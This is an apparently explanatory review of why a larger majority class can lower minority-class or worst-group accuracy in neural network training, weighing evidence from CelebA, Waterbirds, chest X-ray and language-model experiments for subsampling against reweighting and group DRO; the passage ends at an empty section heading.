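# Why a larger majority class can lower accuracy on minority classes in neural network training, and the evidence for subsampling the majority

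## Classes, groups, memorisation and three ways to balance data

A training set has class imbalance when some labels have far more examples than others. This happens wherever the thing of interest is rare, as in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, and neural networks trained on such data tend to do worst on the rare labels. Researchers often study the problem using CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, by training networks to decide whether the person in a picture has blond hair. Of the 162,770 training photographs, only 1,387 (0.85%) show blond men.

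Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard image network on these photographs until it fitted nearly all of them. The network classified 94.8% of new photographs correctly, but only 41.1% of those in the combination of hair colour and sex where it did worst, which is worse than guessing. A failure of this kind barely lowers average accuracy. A classifier that mislabelled every blond man and nobody else would still score above 99% on photographs in these proportions.

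More photographs of blond men would presumably help. The odd finding is that fewer photographs of everyone else can help too.

### Classes, groups and features

A class is the set of examples that share a label. For this task, CelebA has two classes, blond (24,267 photographs) and not blond (138,503). Blond is the minority class, and the other is 5.7 times as large. A group is the set of examples that share both a label and another attribute, here the person's sex. Blond men are the smallest of the four groups, and non-blond women are the largest, with 71,629 photographs. "The majority" can therefore mean a class or a group, and a method that balances the classes may leave the groups very uneven.

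Per-class test loss is the share of new examples of one class that the model gets wrong. Worst-group error is the highest test error in any group. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) write it as the maximum over groups g of Pr(θ(x) ≠ y | g), where θ(x) is the model's answer for input x and y is the true label. Worst-group accuracy is one minus worst-group error.

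Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples. Every photograph counts equally, so blond men supply less than 1% of the average. Accuracy on this group still depends on tuning. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports 79.7% accuracy on the worst CelebA group from ordinary training, with the settings and stopping point chosen by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data.

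A network can reach the label by more than one route. Hair colour is a core feature, one that indicates the label in every group. Sex is a spurious feature, which indicates the label only in the majority groups. In CelebA 98% of the men are not blond, so a network that answers "not blond" whenever it detects a man will be right about nearly all men and wrong about exactly the 1,387. (The correlation is lopsided. About 76% of the women are not blond either, so being female is poor evidence of blond hair.)

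### Memorisation

A model is overparameterised when it is large enough to fit every training example with zero error. The network in the 2019 experiment nearly did so, with 99.9% training accuracy on its worst group, but its accuracy on new photographs from that group was only 41.1%. It had learned a way to label the training photographs that did not work reliably on similar new ones.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) informally call this memorising in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They identify blond men as the CelebA group on which overparameterised networks err most. Memorisation means fitting a training example through details peculiar to it, such as an odd shadow or a particular backdrop, rather than through a pattern it shares with others. Theorists call such details data-specific noise, the part of an input that varies from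 example to example and is not the common feature of its class. Blond men may be easy for the network to memorise because there are so few of them.

Memorisation need not be harmful. In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen (2025) argue that when noise differs from class to class, networks can use that noise to classify atypical examples better.

### Subsampling and two kinds of reweighting

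Subsampling discards majority examples at random until the classes, or the groups, are equal in size. Practitioners usually draw the subset once, before training, and then train on it as normal.

Reweighting keeps all the examples but counts the minority ones more, in one of two ways. The first is to multiply their loss. If each example's weight is the inverse of its group's share of the data, a blond man in CelebA counts about 52 times as much as a non-blond woman. The second is to draw minority examples more often, so that each small batch of training data is balanced on average. The network then sees each of the 1,387 photographs of blond men much more often than any given photograph of a non-blond woman. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) points out that the two methods are equivalent in expectation.

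Papers use different names for these methods. LaBonte and colleagues call subsampling "subsetting" and the two kinds of reweighting "upweighting" and "upsampling". Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" only for the version that changes how often examples appear. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2017) uses "undersampling" and "oversampling", and its oversampling duplicates minority examples.

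### The four standard benchmarks

Most of the evidence on groups comes from four datasets, including CelebA and Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds for their 2019 paper by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is a spurious feature because 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land.

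MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence, which is much more common in contradictions. The groups are uneven in size, but the three classes are almost exactly equal, so balancing the classes changes almost nothing.

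CivilComments contains online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. Its spurious feature is the mention of an identity, such as a religion or a sex. Researchers use two versions, one that merges all the identities into a single yes-or-no attribute and one that keeps them separate. Scores on the two are not directly comparable. The counts below are for the merged version.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Groups, from largest to smallest | What group subsampling keeps |
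|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 162,770 | non-blond women 71,629; non-blond men 66,874; blond women 22,880; blond men 1,387 | 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 (3.4%) |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | landbirds on land 3,498; waterbirds on water 1,057; landbirds on water 184; waterbirds on land 56 | 4 × 56 = 224 (4.7%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | without negation: entailment 67,376, neutral 66,630, contradiction 57,498; with negation: contradiction 11,158, neutral 1,992, entailment 1,521 | 6 × 1,521 = 9,126 (4.4%) |
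| CivilComments | 269,038 | non-toxic, no identity 148,186; non-toxic, identity 90,337; toxic, identity 17,784; toxic, no identity 12,731 | 4 × 12,731 = 50,924 (18.9%) |

The counts come from Idrissi and colleagues, with one correction. Their Waterbirds rows appear to swap both the bird and background labels, which would make the smallest group 56 landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, report that the smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land, and LaBonte and colleagues also treat landbirds as the majority class. The swap is easy to miss because the swapped rows still follow the 95% rule.

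Group subsampling cuts the data drastically, leaving 224 pictures on Waterbirds. That can be enough, presumably in part because the image networks in these comparisons had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a much larger collection.

It also matters whether one balances classes or groups. On CelebA, class subsampling keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from 0.85% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, it cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, which reduces the already small group of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the harm class subsampling does on Waterbirds to this loss. Idrissi and colleagues also found that class subsampling did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds, while group subsampling did better.

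### Three claims

Researchers often conflate three claims about majority data. The harm claim is that adding majority examples, with the number of minority examples fixed, lowers accuracy on the minority. The milder no-help claim is that the extra majority examples leave minority accuracy roughly unchanged. The subsampling claim is that training on a balanced subset works better than training on all the data.

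A toy example from Chaudhuri and colleagues shows how they differ. Two classes lie on a line, the majority centred on the left and the minority on the right, with a gap between their training points. The maximum-margin classifier is the linear boundary farthest from the nearest training points on either side, which here is halfway between the rightmost majority point and the leftmost minority point. The majority class then grows.

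If both classes are uniformly distributed, each has a hard edge beyond which no samples fall. A large majority sample already comes close to its edge, so adding more points hardly moves the decision boundary. Extra majority data therefore neither helps nor harms, and subsampling only matches ordinary training.

If both classes are Gaussian, their distributions have no edge, so a larger sample contains more extreme points. Adding majority examples therefore moves the boundary towards the minority class and puts more of that class on the wrong side. Subsampling does better than ordinary training here because it restores the symmetry between the classes. A different procedure that uses all the data can do better than subsampling. If the two classes are known to have the same shape, one can average each class to find its centre and put the boundary midway, and extra majority examples only make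 that estimate more accurate. Whether extra majority data does harm therefore depends on the training procedure.

Real networks show something similar. Buda and colleagues found that imbalance clearly hurt performance. Yet subsampling often did worse than leaving the data unchanged, and oversampling, which discards nothing, did best in almost every comparison on their two smaller datasets.

If subsampling beats ordinary training on minority-class accuracy, the extra majority data did harm, because the balanced subset keeps every minority example and removes only majority examples. A win over reweighting does not show that majority data is harmful. LaBonte and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy collapse over long training runs with both kinds of class reweighting on CelebA and CivilComments, and they suspect that the network overfits the few minority examples that count heavily in training.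 Subsampling avoids that problem, so it could beat reweighting even if the majority examples were harmless.

All three claims can also be false. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) analyses a linear model in which each group has its own relation between input and output. Subsampling generally lowers the minority's error in this model, but raises it when the two relations are identical. Majority examples are then as informative about the minority as the minority's own, and if the majority makes up 90% of the data, subsampling discards four fifths of the useful data.

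Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) prove in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* that, for imbalanced classes, the worst-case guarantee any method can offer depends only on the number of minority examples, so adding majority examples cannot improve it. They also prove that a subsampling method matches this guarantee up to a constant factor. Subsampling is therefore hard to beat in the worst case, but the result does not show that majority data is harmful.

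### Share and count

Testing the claim that a larger majority class lowers minority accuracy requires an experiment that changes only the number of majority examples. Many experiments instead change the majority's share of a fixed total, which also changes the number of minority examples.

The simulations that Sagawa and colleagues ran for their 2020 paper used 3,000 training examples in total. With that total fixed, raising the majority share from 50% to 90% increases the majority from 1,500 examples to 2,700 and cuts the minority from 1,500 to 300. Error on the minority groups rises with the majority share, but either change could be responsible. A count experiment would keep the minority at 300 examples while increasing the majority from 300 to 2,700, so a loss of minority data could not explain any drop in accuracy.

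Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, give a formula that keeps the two apart. They model the loss on group g as

loss ≈ σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total, and the other symbols are constants to estimate from data. In a share experiment n stays fixed and only the first term moves. In a count experiment n_g stays fixed and only the second term moves, and it can only shrink as n grows. The formula thus lets majority data help (τ above zero) or make no difference (τ at zero). It has no way to express harm, so a good fit is no evidence that harm is absent.

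Experiments that vary a subgroup's share of the data can also be misread in the other direction. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fixed the size of the training set and varied one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the training images showed only older patients or none. This means that images of younger patients were worth about as much as images of older ones, not that they were useless. On images of skin lesions, accuracy for one source of images was almost 10% lower when training included none from that source. This drop shows that a subgroup's own images are worth more than other images, but the other images could still have helped.

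Buda and colleagues instead started with balanced data and cut the minority classes, for example from 5,000 examples to 500, while keeping the majority count fixed. Their results are evidence about the harm from having few minority examples and how best to reduce it, but only indirect evidence about whether a larger majority makes things worse. Chatterji and colleagues tested that more directly. They started with 2,500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs, then added only cats, only dogs, or both in the original ratio.

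## Experiments that change the size of the majority

### More cats, the same number of dogs

Chatterji and colleagues took 2,500 cats and 500 dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, leaving 2,500 spare cats and 4,500 spare dogs to add later. They put 80% of these images from each class into the training set and kept the rest for validation. Adding all the spare cats raises the number of training cats from 2,000 to 4,500, or from 5 per dog to about 11, while the number of training dogs stays at 400.

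Unlike ordinary training, both of their main losses reweight the classes so that cats and dogs carry equal total weight however many cats there are. One is the standard cross-entropy loss with these weights. The other, the VS loss, also rescales and shifts the network's output by amounts that depend on class size. They used the weighted loss on the validation set to decide when to stop each run, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

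Adding only dogs raised test accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cats barely changed it and sometimes lowered it, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute to added bias in the classifier. When they added five cats with every dog, accuracy was less than two points higher than with the extra dogs alone. They saw similar trends with two losses designed for imbalanced data: the tilted loss, which emphasises the examples with the highest loss, and group DRO, which emphasises the class with the highest loss.

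These scores average the accuracy on cats and on dogs, the minority class, because the test set has 1,000 of each. If extra cats made the network four points better on cats and four points worse on dogs, the score would not change. Extra cats probably help the network recognise cats at least a little, so a flat average may well hide some loss on dogs. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a larger majority does not improve balanced accuracy, but it is only weak evidence that a larger majority harms the minority class. It also did not test ordinary training, where extra cats would also take up a growing share of the loss and accuracy on dogs would probably be worse.

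The choice of stopping point matters in experiments like this one because models often learn a minority late. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) includes a test in which boosted decision trees predict income from census records, with ten trees added at a time. The minority group took much longer than the majority group to reach 85% accuracy on the training data, then caught up. On test data it did not reach 85% in the reported runs. The delay was largest under strong imbalance, and neural networks showed the same pattern. If every run stops at the same step, a delay could therefore look like lasting damage. Chatterji and colleagues reduced this risk by using the weighted validation loss to decide when to stop.

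### A larger majority share and a stronger shortcut

Sagawa and colleagues ran simulations on synthetic data divided into groups by a label y and a spurious attribute a, each either +1 or −1. The label and attribute agree in the majority groups and disagree in the minority groups. Each input has 100 core features, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and variance σ²_core, and 100 spurious features, drawn from a normal distribution with mean a and variance σ²_spu.

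In the default setting, σ²_core is 100 and σ²_spu is 1, so the spurious attribute a is far easier to infer from the input than the label y. Averaging the 100 core numbers estimates y with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier that used this average would be wrong about 16% of the time in every group. Averaging the spurious numbers recovers the attribute almost perfectly, so a model that relied on them would classify nearly every majority example correctly and nearly every minority example incorrectly.

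The model is a logistic regression on random features. A fixed random matrix transforms the input, and training adjusts only the weights on the result, with minority examples counting more in the loss. Using more random features makes the model larger without changing anything else. With 90% of the 3,000 examples in the majority groups, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training data. Very large models fitted all of it, but their worst-group error levelled off at around 55%. Their average error was still lower than the small models', because they did very well on the majority groups.

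When the groups were equal in size, the pattern reversed, and large models had lower worst-group error than every small model. As the majority's share rose above half, worst-group error rose for both small and large models, but it rose more for the large ones.

As in any share experiment, the shrinking minority may account for part of this trend. Trends across imbalance ratios are ambiguous in the same way, because the ratio can rise when the minority shrinks as well as when the majority grows. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), for instance, reports that deep networks classify worse as the imbalance ratio rises, and that duplicating minority examples recovers only part of the lost performance.

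Sagawa and colleagues also varied the noise in the spurious features while keeping every group the same size, so the scarcity of minority examples cannot explain the differences. Less noise in the spurious features made large models worse on the minority groups and hardly affected small ones. Small models did better than large ones only when the spurious features were at least as informative as the core ones. When the spurious features carried no information, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, even though the minority groups together still had only 300 examples.

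Removing the spurious signal also makes majority examples exactly as useful as minority ones, so the model effectively has 3,000 relevant examples where it previously had far fewer. Part of the improvement may come from these extra examples, so the improvement alone doesn't show that majority examples do harm whenever they offer a shortcut. The 55% error rate is better evidence of harm, though it is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. To do worse than guessing, the large models must have learned something misleading for the minority, and they could have learned it only from the majority examples.

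### Data from other groups and other hospitals

Evidence from real datasets is mixed on how much a group benefits from other groups' data. Rolf and colleagues trained models on five datasets, using many combinations of group size and total size, and fitted their formula to the results. Its constant τ measures how much a group gains from the total amount of data, whichever group that data comes from.

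When a model classified CIFAR-10 pictures by whether their subject travels by air or by land, τ was almost zero for both animals and vehicles, so pictures of one group apparently did not improve accuracy on the other. On skin lesions, τ was almost zero for patients aged 55 and over but 0.61 for younger ones, so images of older patients improved accuracy on younger patients but not the other way round. On book reviews, online course records and census data, the total number of training examples mattered a good deal for every group.

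The book reviews show how much a larger majority can help the minority group. The task is to predict a rating from one to five, and the groups are history and fantasy. On the fitted curve, adding 45,000 fantasy reviews to a training set of 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy reviews lowers the average error on history from about 0.69 to 0.54 rating points.

The estimates near zero are less informative than they look because the formula cannot represent a harmful effect. They are also very uncertain, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the numbers literally.

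Rolf and colleagues' clearest evidence of harm comes from a different experiment. The skin lesion collection combines several studies. The largest, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its images were benign. Leaving SONIC out of training raised AUROC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one.

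Adding SONIC is close to an experiment that varies only the size of the majority class, since it adds thousands of benign images and no malignant ones. The extra data made the model slightly worse at ranking malignant images above benign ones. If the model had only become less likely to answer "malignant" overall, it would still rank the images in the same order, and its AUROC would not change. The likely reason for the worse ranking is that SONIC images differ from the rest in more than their labels, and the model learns to treat whatever identifies them as a sign of "benign". The experiment does not show that 7,401 more benign images from the existing studies would have had the same effect.

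Groups differ greatly in how much they depend on their own data, and Alloula and colleagues attribute this to how far apart the pre-trained model places the groups in its internal representation. This distance correlated with the results. They also tested whether a group needs more of its own data if it was rare in pre-training, if the initial model does badly on it, or if its classes are uneven, but none of these common explanations consistently matched the results. For models in which only the last layer is retrained, they prove that if two groups have nearly identical representations within each class, changing the mix of groups can't make much difference to either group's accuracy. Majority data can then substitute for minority data, but it may be a poor substitute if the representations are far apart.

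In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used chest X-rays from four sources, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images, and nine labels such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on images from both hospitals and recorded each network's lowest accuracy among four groups, the patients with and without the disease at each hospital. This favoured the larger training set, which also came from both hospitals.

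Even so, worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). Keeping the training set the same size by sampling from the two hospitals raised that share to 51%. More images therefore help in themselves, but something about combining the sources lowers worst-group accuracy.

Compton and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to networks using the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Hospitals differ in how common each disease is. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of images at one hospital and 1.3% at another, so when their images are combined, the hospital becomes a clue to the diagnosis. Networks can easily identify the hospital. In each of two pairs of hospitals, a network could tell which hospital an image came from with 99.6% accuracy, using only the central 8 × 8 pixels. If networks use this clue, accuracy should rise for patients whose diagnosis fits it and fall for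 the others. That happened in 37 of the 47 cases in which worst-group accuracy fell.

Extra data almost always improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see, and often reduced it for pneumonia, which is harder. For most diseases, it also did more harm when the added hospital had few cases compared with the original one. Most of the new images then belong to the majority class, "no disease", which could push a network towards answering "no disease" more often even if it did not recognise which hospital an image came from.

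Their remedy does not separate the two explanations. They discarded images without the disease from the hospital where it was rarer until the disease was equally common at both. The hospital then no longer predicts the disease, but the overall share of patients with the disease also rises. Where adding a hospital had done harm, balancing improved on the unbalanced combination in 45 of 47 cases, and in 33 of those 45 it also beat training on the original hospital alone. Where adding a hospital had helped, balancing made things worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because of the lost data. Subsampling therefore reliably helped here only when the extra data had been harmful.

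### Competition for capacity in language models

A majority could also lower accuracy on the minority by using up a model's limited capacity, even without a misleading shortcut. Language models are a natural place to look for this effect because they train on far more ordinary web text than specialised material. In this case, the majority and minority are kinds of text rather than classes or groups.

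Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, wrote biographies of fictional people, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer. They mixed these with web pages, trained models from scratch, and counted how many facts each model completed correctly. In one set of runs, models with 70 million parameters were trained on 32 billion tokens (word fragments) drawn from web pages and 320,000 biographies. Recall stayed near zero when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, and began to climb steadily only above 30%. For models with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies, recall rose from near zero when biographies were 30% of the mixture to 80% when they were 40%.

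On their own, these runs have the same weakness as any experiment on shares, since the model sees each biography less often when biographies make up a smaller share of the mixture. Gu and colleagues therefore trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long with biographies at 20% of the mixture. It saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. In the shorter runs, recall had begun to rise at shares that gave the model only 300 to 450 viewings of each biography. The long run included many more viewings of each biography and far more web text, yet the model recalled less, which is strong evidence that the majority data interfered with learning the biographies.

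They explain the sudden jumps by treating the model as a learner with a fixed storage budget that it spends wherever a unit of storage reduces the loss most. Let r be the biographies' share of the mixture, p the frequency of each fact within the biographies, and F(M) the best possible loss on web text with capacity M. The learner stores no biographical facts as long as

−F′(M) > p · r / (1 − r)

The left side is how much one more unit of capacity reduces the loss on web text, and the right side is how much it reduces the loss on biographies, adjusted for the mixture. The left side is larger for a small model because it still has so much to learn about web text. As the model grows, the left side shrinks until storing biographical facts reduces the loss more. All the facts are equally frequent, so they become worth storing at the same model size, which explains the jump.

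If loss on web text follows a power law with exponent α, the model size needed grows roughly as (1/(rp)) raised to the power 1/(α+1). With Gu and colleagues' estimate of α = 0.283, halving a small share of biographies multiplies the required model size by about 1.7. A related prediction of how the minimum frequency of a learnable fact falls with model size was fairly accurate. The predicted exponent was 1.283, and the measured one was 1.152.

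Gu and colleagues also found a form of subsampling that works, but it discards minority data. With 1.28 million biographies in the pool, a 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of them. Recall rose to 23.5% when they kept a random 25% of the biographies and to 37.5% when they kept 50%, but it dropped back to near zero when they kept 62.5%. Fewer biographies in the same share of the mixture means that each appears more often, which lifts the facts above the threshold. Cutting the web text would also make each biography more frequent, but raising the biographies' share to 30% without subsampling reduced accuracy on general tasks by about two points, and the model still recalled almost no biographies.

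The storage account assumes that training finds the best use of capacity. To study what happens during training, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted two artificial tasks into the training data of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters (*Why Larger Models Learn More*). One task was to compare tokens by a hidden order, and the other was addition that wraps around at a fixed number. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks.

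One of their experiments kept the total amounts of majority and minority data constant and varied how many updates on ordinary text came between one set of comparison-task examples and the next. They inserted one example in every batch, or ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to a hundred in every hundredth. Longer gaps led to higher loss on the task, which differences in the total amount of either kind of data cannot explain.

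Huang and colleagues conclude that in small models, updates from ordinary text overwrite what the model has just learned about the rare task. They measured how closely these updates lined up with the direction the task required in the relevant neurons. In a 20-million-parameter model, the average similarity was 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing what the model had learned. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity was nearly zero, so the model could retain a little from each set of task examples and build on it with the next.

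Two other papers also find competition for storage. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) report in *Cram Less to Fit More* that models store less than their capacity allows when their training data contains more facts than they can hold, and that the shortfall is greater when a few facts are much more frequent than the rest. They propose pruning the training data to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies, which resembles subsampling. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) reports competition between two versions of the same facts. Models with 35 million parameters learned nearly all the facts in question-and-answer form, but used less of their limited capacity for biographies containing the same facts.

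These results seem to contradict the simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, in which larger models did worse on the minority. The reason is probably that the majority does harm in a different way in each case. Web text contains no wrong birthplaces for the invented people, so it does harm only by taking up room in the model or overwriting what the model has learned, and both effects are smaller in a larger model. In the simulations, the majority examples teach the model a pattern that gives the wrong answer for the minority. A larger model has more room to learn that pattern while memorising the exceptions, which can make it less accurate on the minority.

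### The designs side by side

| Study | What changed | What stayed fixed | Finding | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, cats and dogs | Number of cats | Number of dogs; equal total weight for each class | Balanced accuracy flat, sometimes lower | Supports no-help; hints at harm |
| Sagawa and colleagues, simulations by share | Majority groups' share | Total of 3,000 examples | Worst-group error rises with the share; large models beat small ones at equal shares | Harm, mixed with minority scarcity |
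| Sagawa and colleagues, simulations by noise | Noise in the spurious features | Size of every group | Large models do worse as the shortcut gets clearer | Harm, mixed with loss of useful majority data |
| Rolf and colleagues, fitted curves | Group size and total size | Model and task within each dataset | Other groups' data useless in some datasets, helpful in others | No-help; the formula cannot show harm |
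| Rolf and colleagues, skin lesions | 7,401 benign images from one study | The other 9,564 images | AUROC 0.905 without them, 0.890 with them | Harm, from a source that differs in other ways |
| Compton and colleagues, X-rays | A second hospital's images, with or without balancing | The first hospital's images, except where balancing removed some | Adding lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases; balancing then helped in 45 of the 47 | Harm and subsampling, both with many exceptions |
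| Gu and colleagues, biographies | Share of web text; length of training | Model size; set of biographies | Almost no recall after about 3,000 viewings at a 20% share | Harm when capacity is limited |
| Huang and colleagues, inserted tasks | Gap between sets of rare examples | Total amount of each kind of data | Longer gaps raise loss on the rare task | Harm through overwriting |

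## Benchmark comparisons of subsampling with methods that keep all the data

### Larger networks on CelebA and Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues turned to subsampling after reweighting failed. In the image experiments for their 2020 paper, they trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, reweighting the loss so that all four groups counted equally. The narrowest network was too small to fit all the training photographs, and its worst-group error was 12.4% on those photographs and 25.6% on new ones. Wide networks fitted every training photograph, but their worst-group error on new ones rose above 60%. Average error fell as the networks grew.

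The same thing happened on Waterbirds with a simpler model. The researchers passed each picture through a fixed, pre-trained network and fitted a logistic regression to random features of its output. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a model with 90 random features. This model misclassified 17.7% of the training pictures in the group where it did worst. Among models large enough to fit all the training pictures, the best had a worst-group error of 42.4%.

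With ordinary training, worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every size, even for models whose average error was below 5%.

They then subsampled the groups in CelebA and trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data with the ordinary loss. A wide network had a worst-group error of 15.1%, ten percentage points lower than the best reweighted network. Its average error was about the same (11.1% against 11.3%). On the subsampled versions of both datasets, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average.

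Worst-group error fell from above 50% under ordinary training to 15.1% with the subset. Since the subset keeps every blond man, this is evidence that the 157,000 photographs it leaves out had hurt accuracy on the worst group. They did help elsewhere, since average error was as low as 4.6% with all the photographs.

The result for reweighting is less general because it depends on weight decay, a penalty on large weights in the network. Counting some examples more has little effect on the solution once a network fits them all, so reweighting helps little unless something prevents a perfect fit. When Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty a thousand times stronger, wide reweighted networks no longer fitted every photograph, and their worst-group error was much lower. On CelebA, though, the best reweighted network was still a small one. On Waterbirds, subsampling did well at most penalty strengths,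 while ordinary training did badly at all of them.

### Seven methods with the same tuning

Because results depend so much on settings, a fair comparison has to tune every method equally. Idrissi and colleagues did this for seven methods on the four standard benchmarks. They used BERT, a language model pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, and an image network pre-trained on ImageNet. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and ran each combination five times. They picked the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

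Five of the methods were ordinary training, subsampling by class, subsampling by group, reweighting by class, and reweighting by group. Reweighting here meant drawing minority examples more often. The sixth, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data in which those examples appear many times. It relies on the first network's mistakes being mostly examples that contradict the shortcut, so it needs no group labels for training.

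The seventh is group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation. It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models θ: the maximum over groups g of (average loss of θ on group g)

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group and shifts weight during training towards groups whose loss is currently high. Reweighting fixes the weights in advance from the group sizes, so a small group keeps a large weight even if it is easy to learn. Under group DRO, that weight would soon shift to a harder group.

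| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
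| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group subsampling had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training on all four datasets, by 5.9 percentage points on CelebA, 3.6 on Waterbirds, 1.3 on MultiNLI and 10.5 on CivilComments. Only the MultiNLI gap is about as small as the spread between repeated runs.

Subsampling's lead over group reweighting is negligible, with the two within 1.5 points of each other on every dataset. Among the three methods that use group labels, the only statistically reliable difference was group DRO's better result on MultiNLI. With careful tuning, subsampling matched group reweighting while training on between 3% and 19% of the examples, but it did not beat the methods that keep all the data.

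### The MultiNLI exception

Group DRO's higher average comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and no other method reached 70%. Over the other three datasets, group subsampling averaged 82.2%, while group DRO and group reweighting both averaged 81.3%.

Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the shortcut in MultiNLI is too weak for balancing to be worthwhile. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Balancing the groups removes the shortcut completely, but subsampling discards 96% of the data to do so. Group DRO can use the losses to avoid penalising the shortcut more than necessary.

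The cost of discarded data cannot be the whole explanation, because group reweighting discards nothing and scored just 69.6%, less than a point above group subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues answer that reweighting amounts to subsampling if training stops early. The network has by then seen the minority examples many times, but only some of the majority. After k random draws from a majority of N examples, the expected number of different examples seen is

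N · (1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

They calculate that their best reweighted CelebA network was trained on only 44% of the majority examples. That figure matches a single pass, in which the number of draws equals the size of the dataset. But their table of best settings lists about six passes for this network, for which the same calculation gives about 97%. On MultiNLI, the best reweighted network was trained for two passes, which cover roughly 64% of the largest group, while group subsampling keeps 2% of it.

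The two methods used very different amounts of majority data but reached almost the same accuracy. This supports the claim that extra majority data doesn't help once the groups are balanced, since tens of thousands of extra majority examples seem to add little to worst-group accuracy. It also suggests that group DRO did better on MultiNLI because it adjusts its weights during training, not because it had more data.

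### What happens with less tuning

The methods' results differ much more when tuning is restricted. Idrissi and colleagues repeated the selection, first choosing settings by average validation accuracy, as someone without group labels would have to. They then went back to choosing by worst-group accuracy but ruled out early stopping and strong weight decay. The last two columns below are the fully tuned averages minus the drops they report.

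| Method | Full tuning | Chosen by average accuracy | No early stopping, weak weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 57.9 | 64.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 | 64.2 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 | 61.1 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 61.2 | 66.4 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 70.2 |

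Group subsampling ranked first in both restricted comparisons. Without early stopping and strong weight decay, it lost 1.5 points, while every other method lost between 6.5 and 12. The training curves show that worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined for both kinds of reweighting and for group DRO, but stayed fairly steady for group subsampling, especially on Waterbirds.

The main advantage of subsampling over reweighting is thus that it is hard to get wrong. It is also faster, with a pass through the data taking a median of 5 minutes with group subsampling, compared with 33 with group reweighting and 39 with group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first for these reasons. They also conclude that if a few hundred or a few thousand examples are enough, either the benchmark tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods fail to make good use of the remaining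 data.

### Subsampling classes instead of groups

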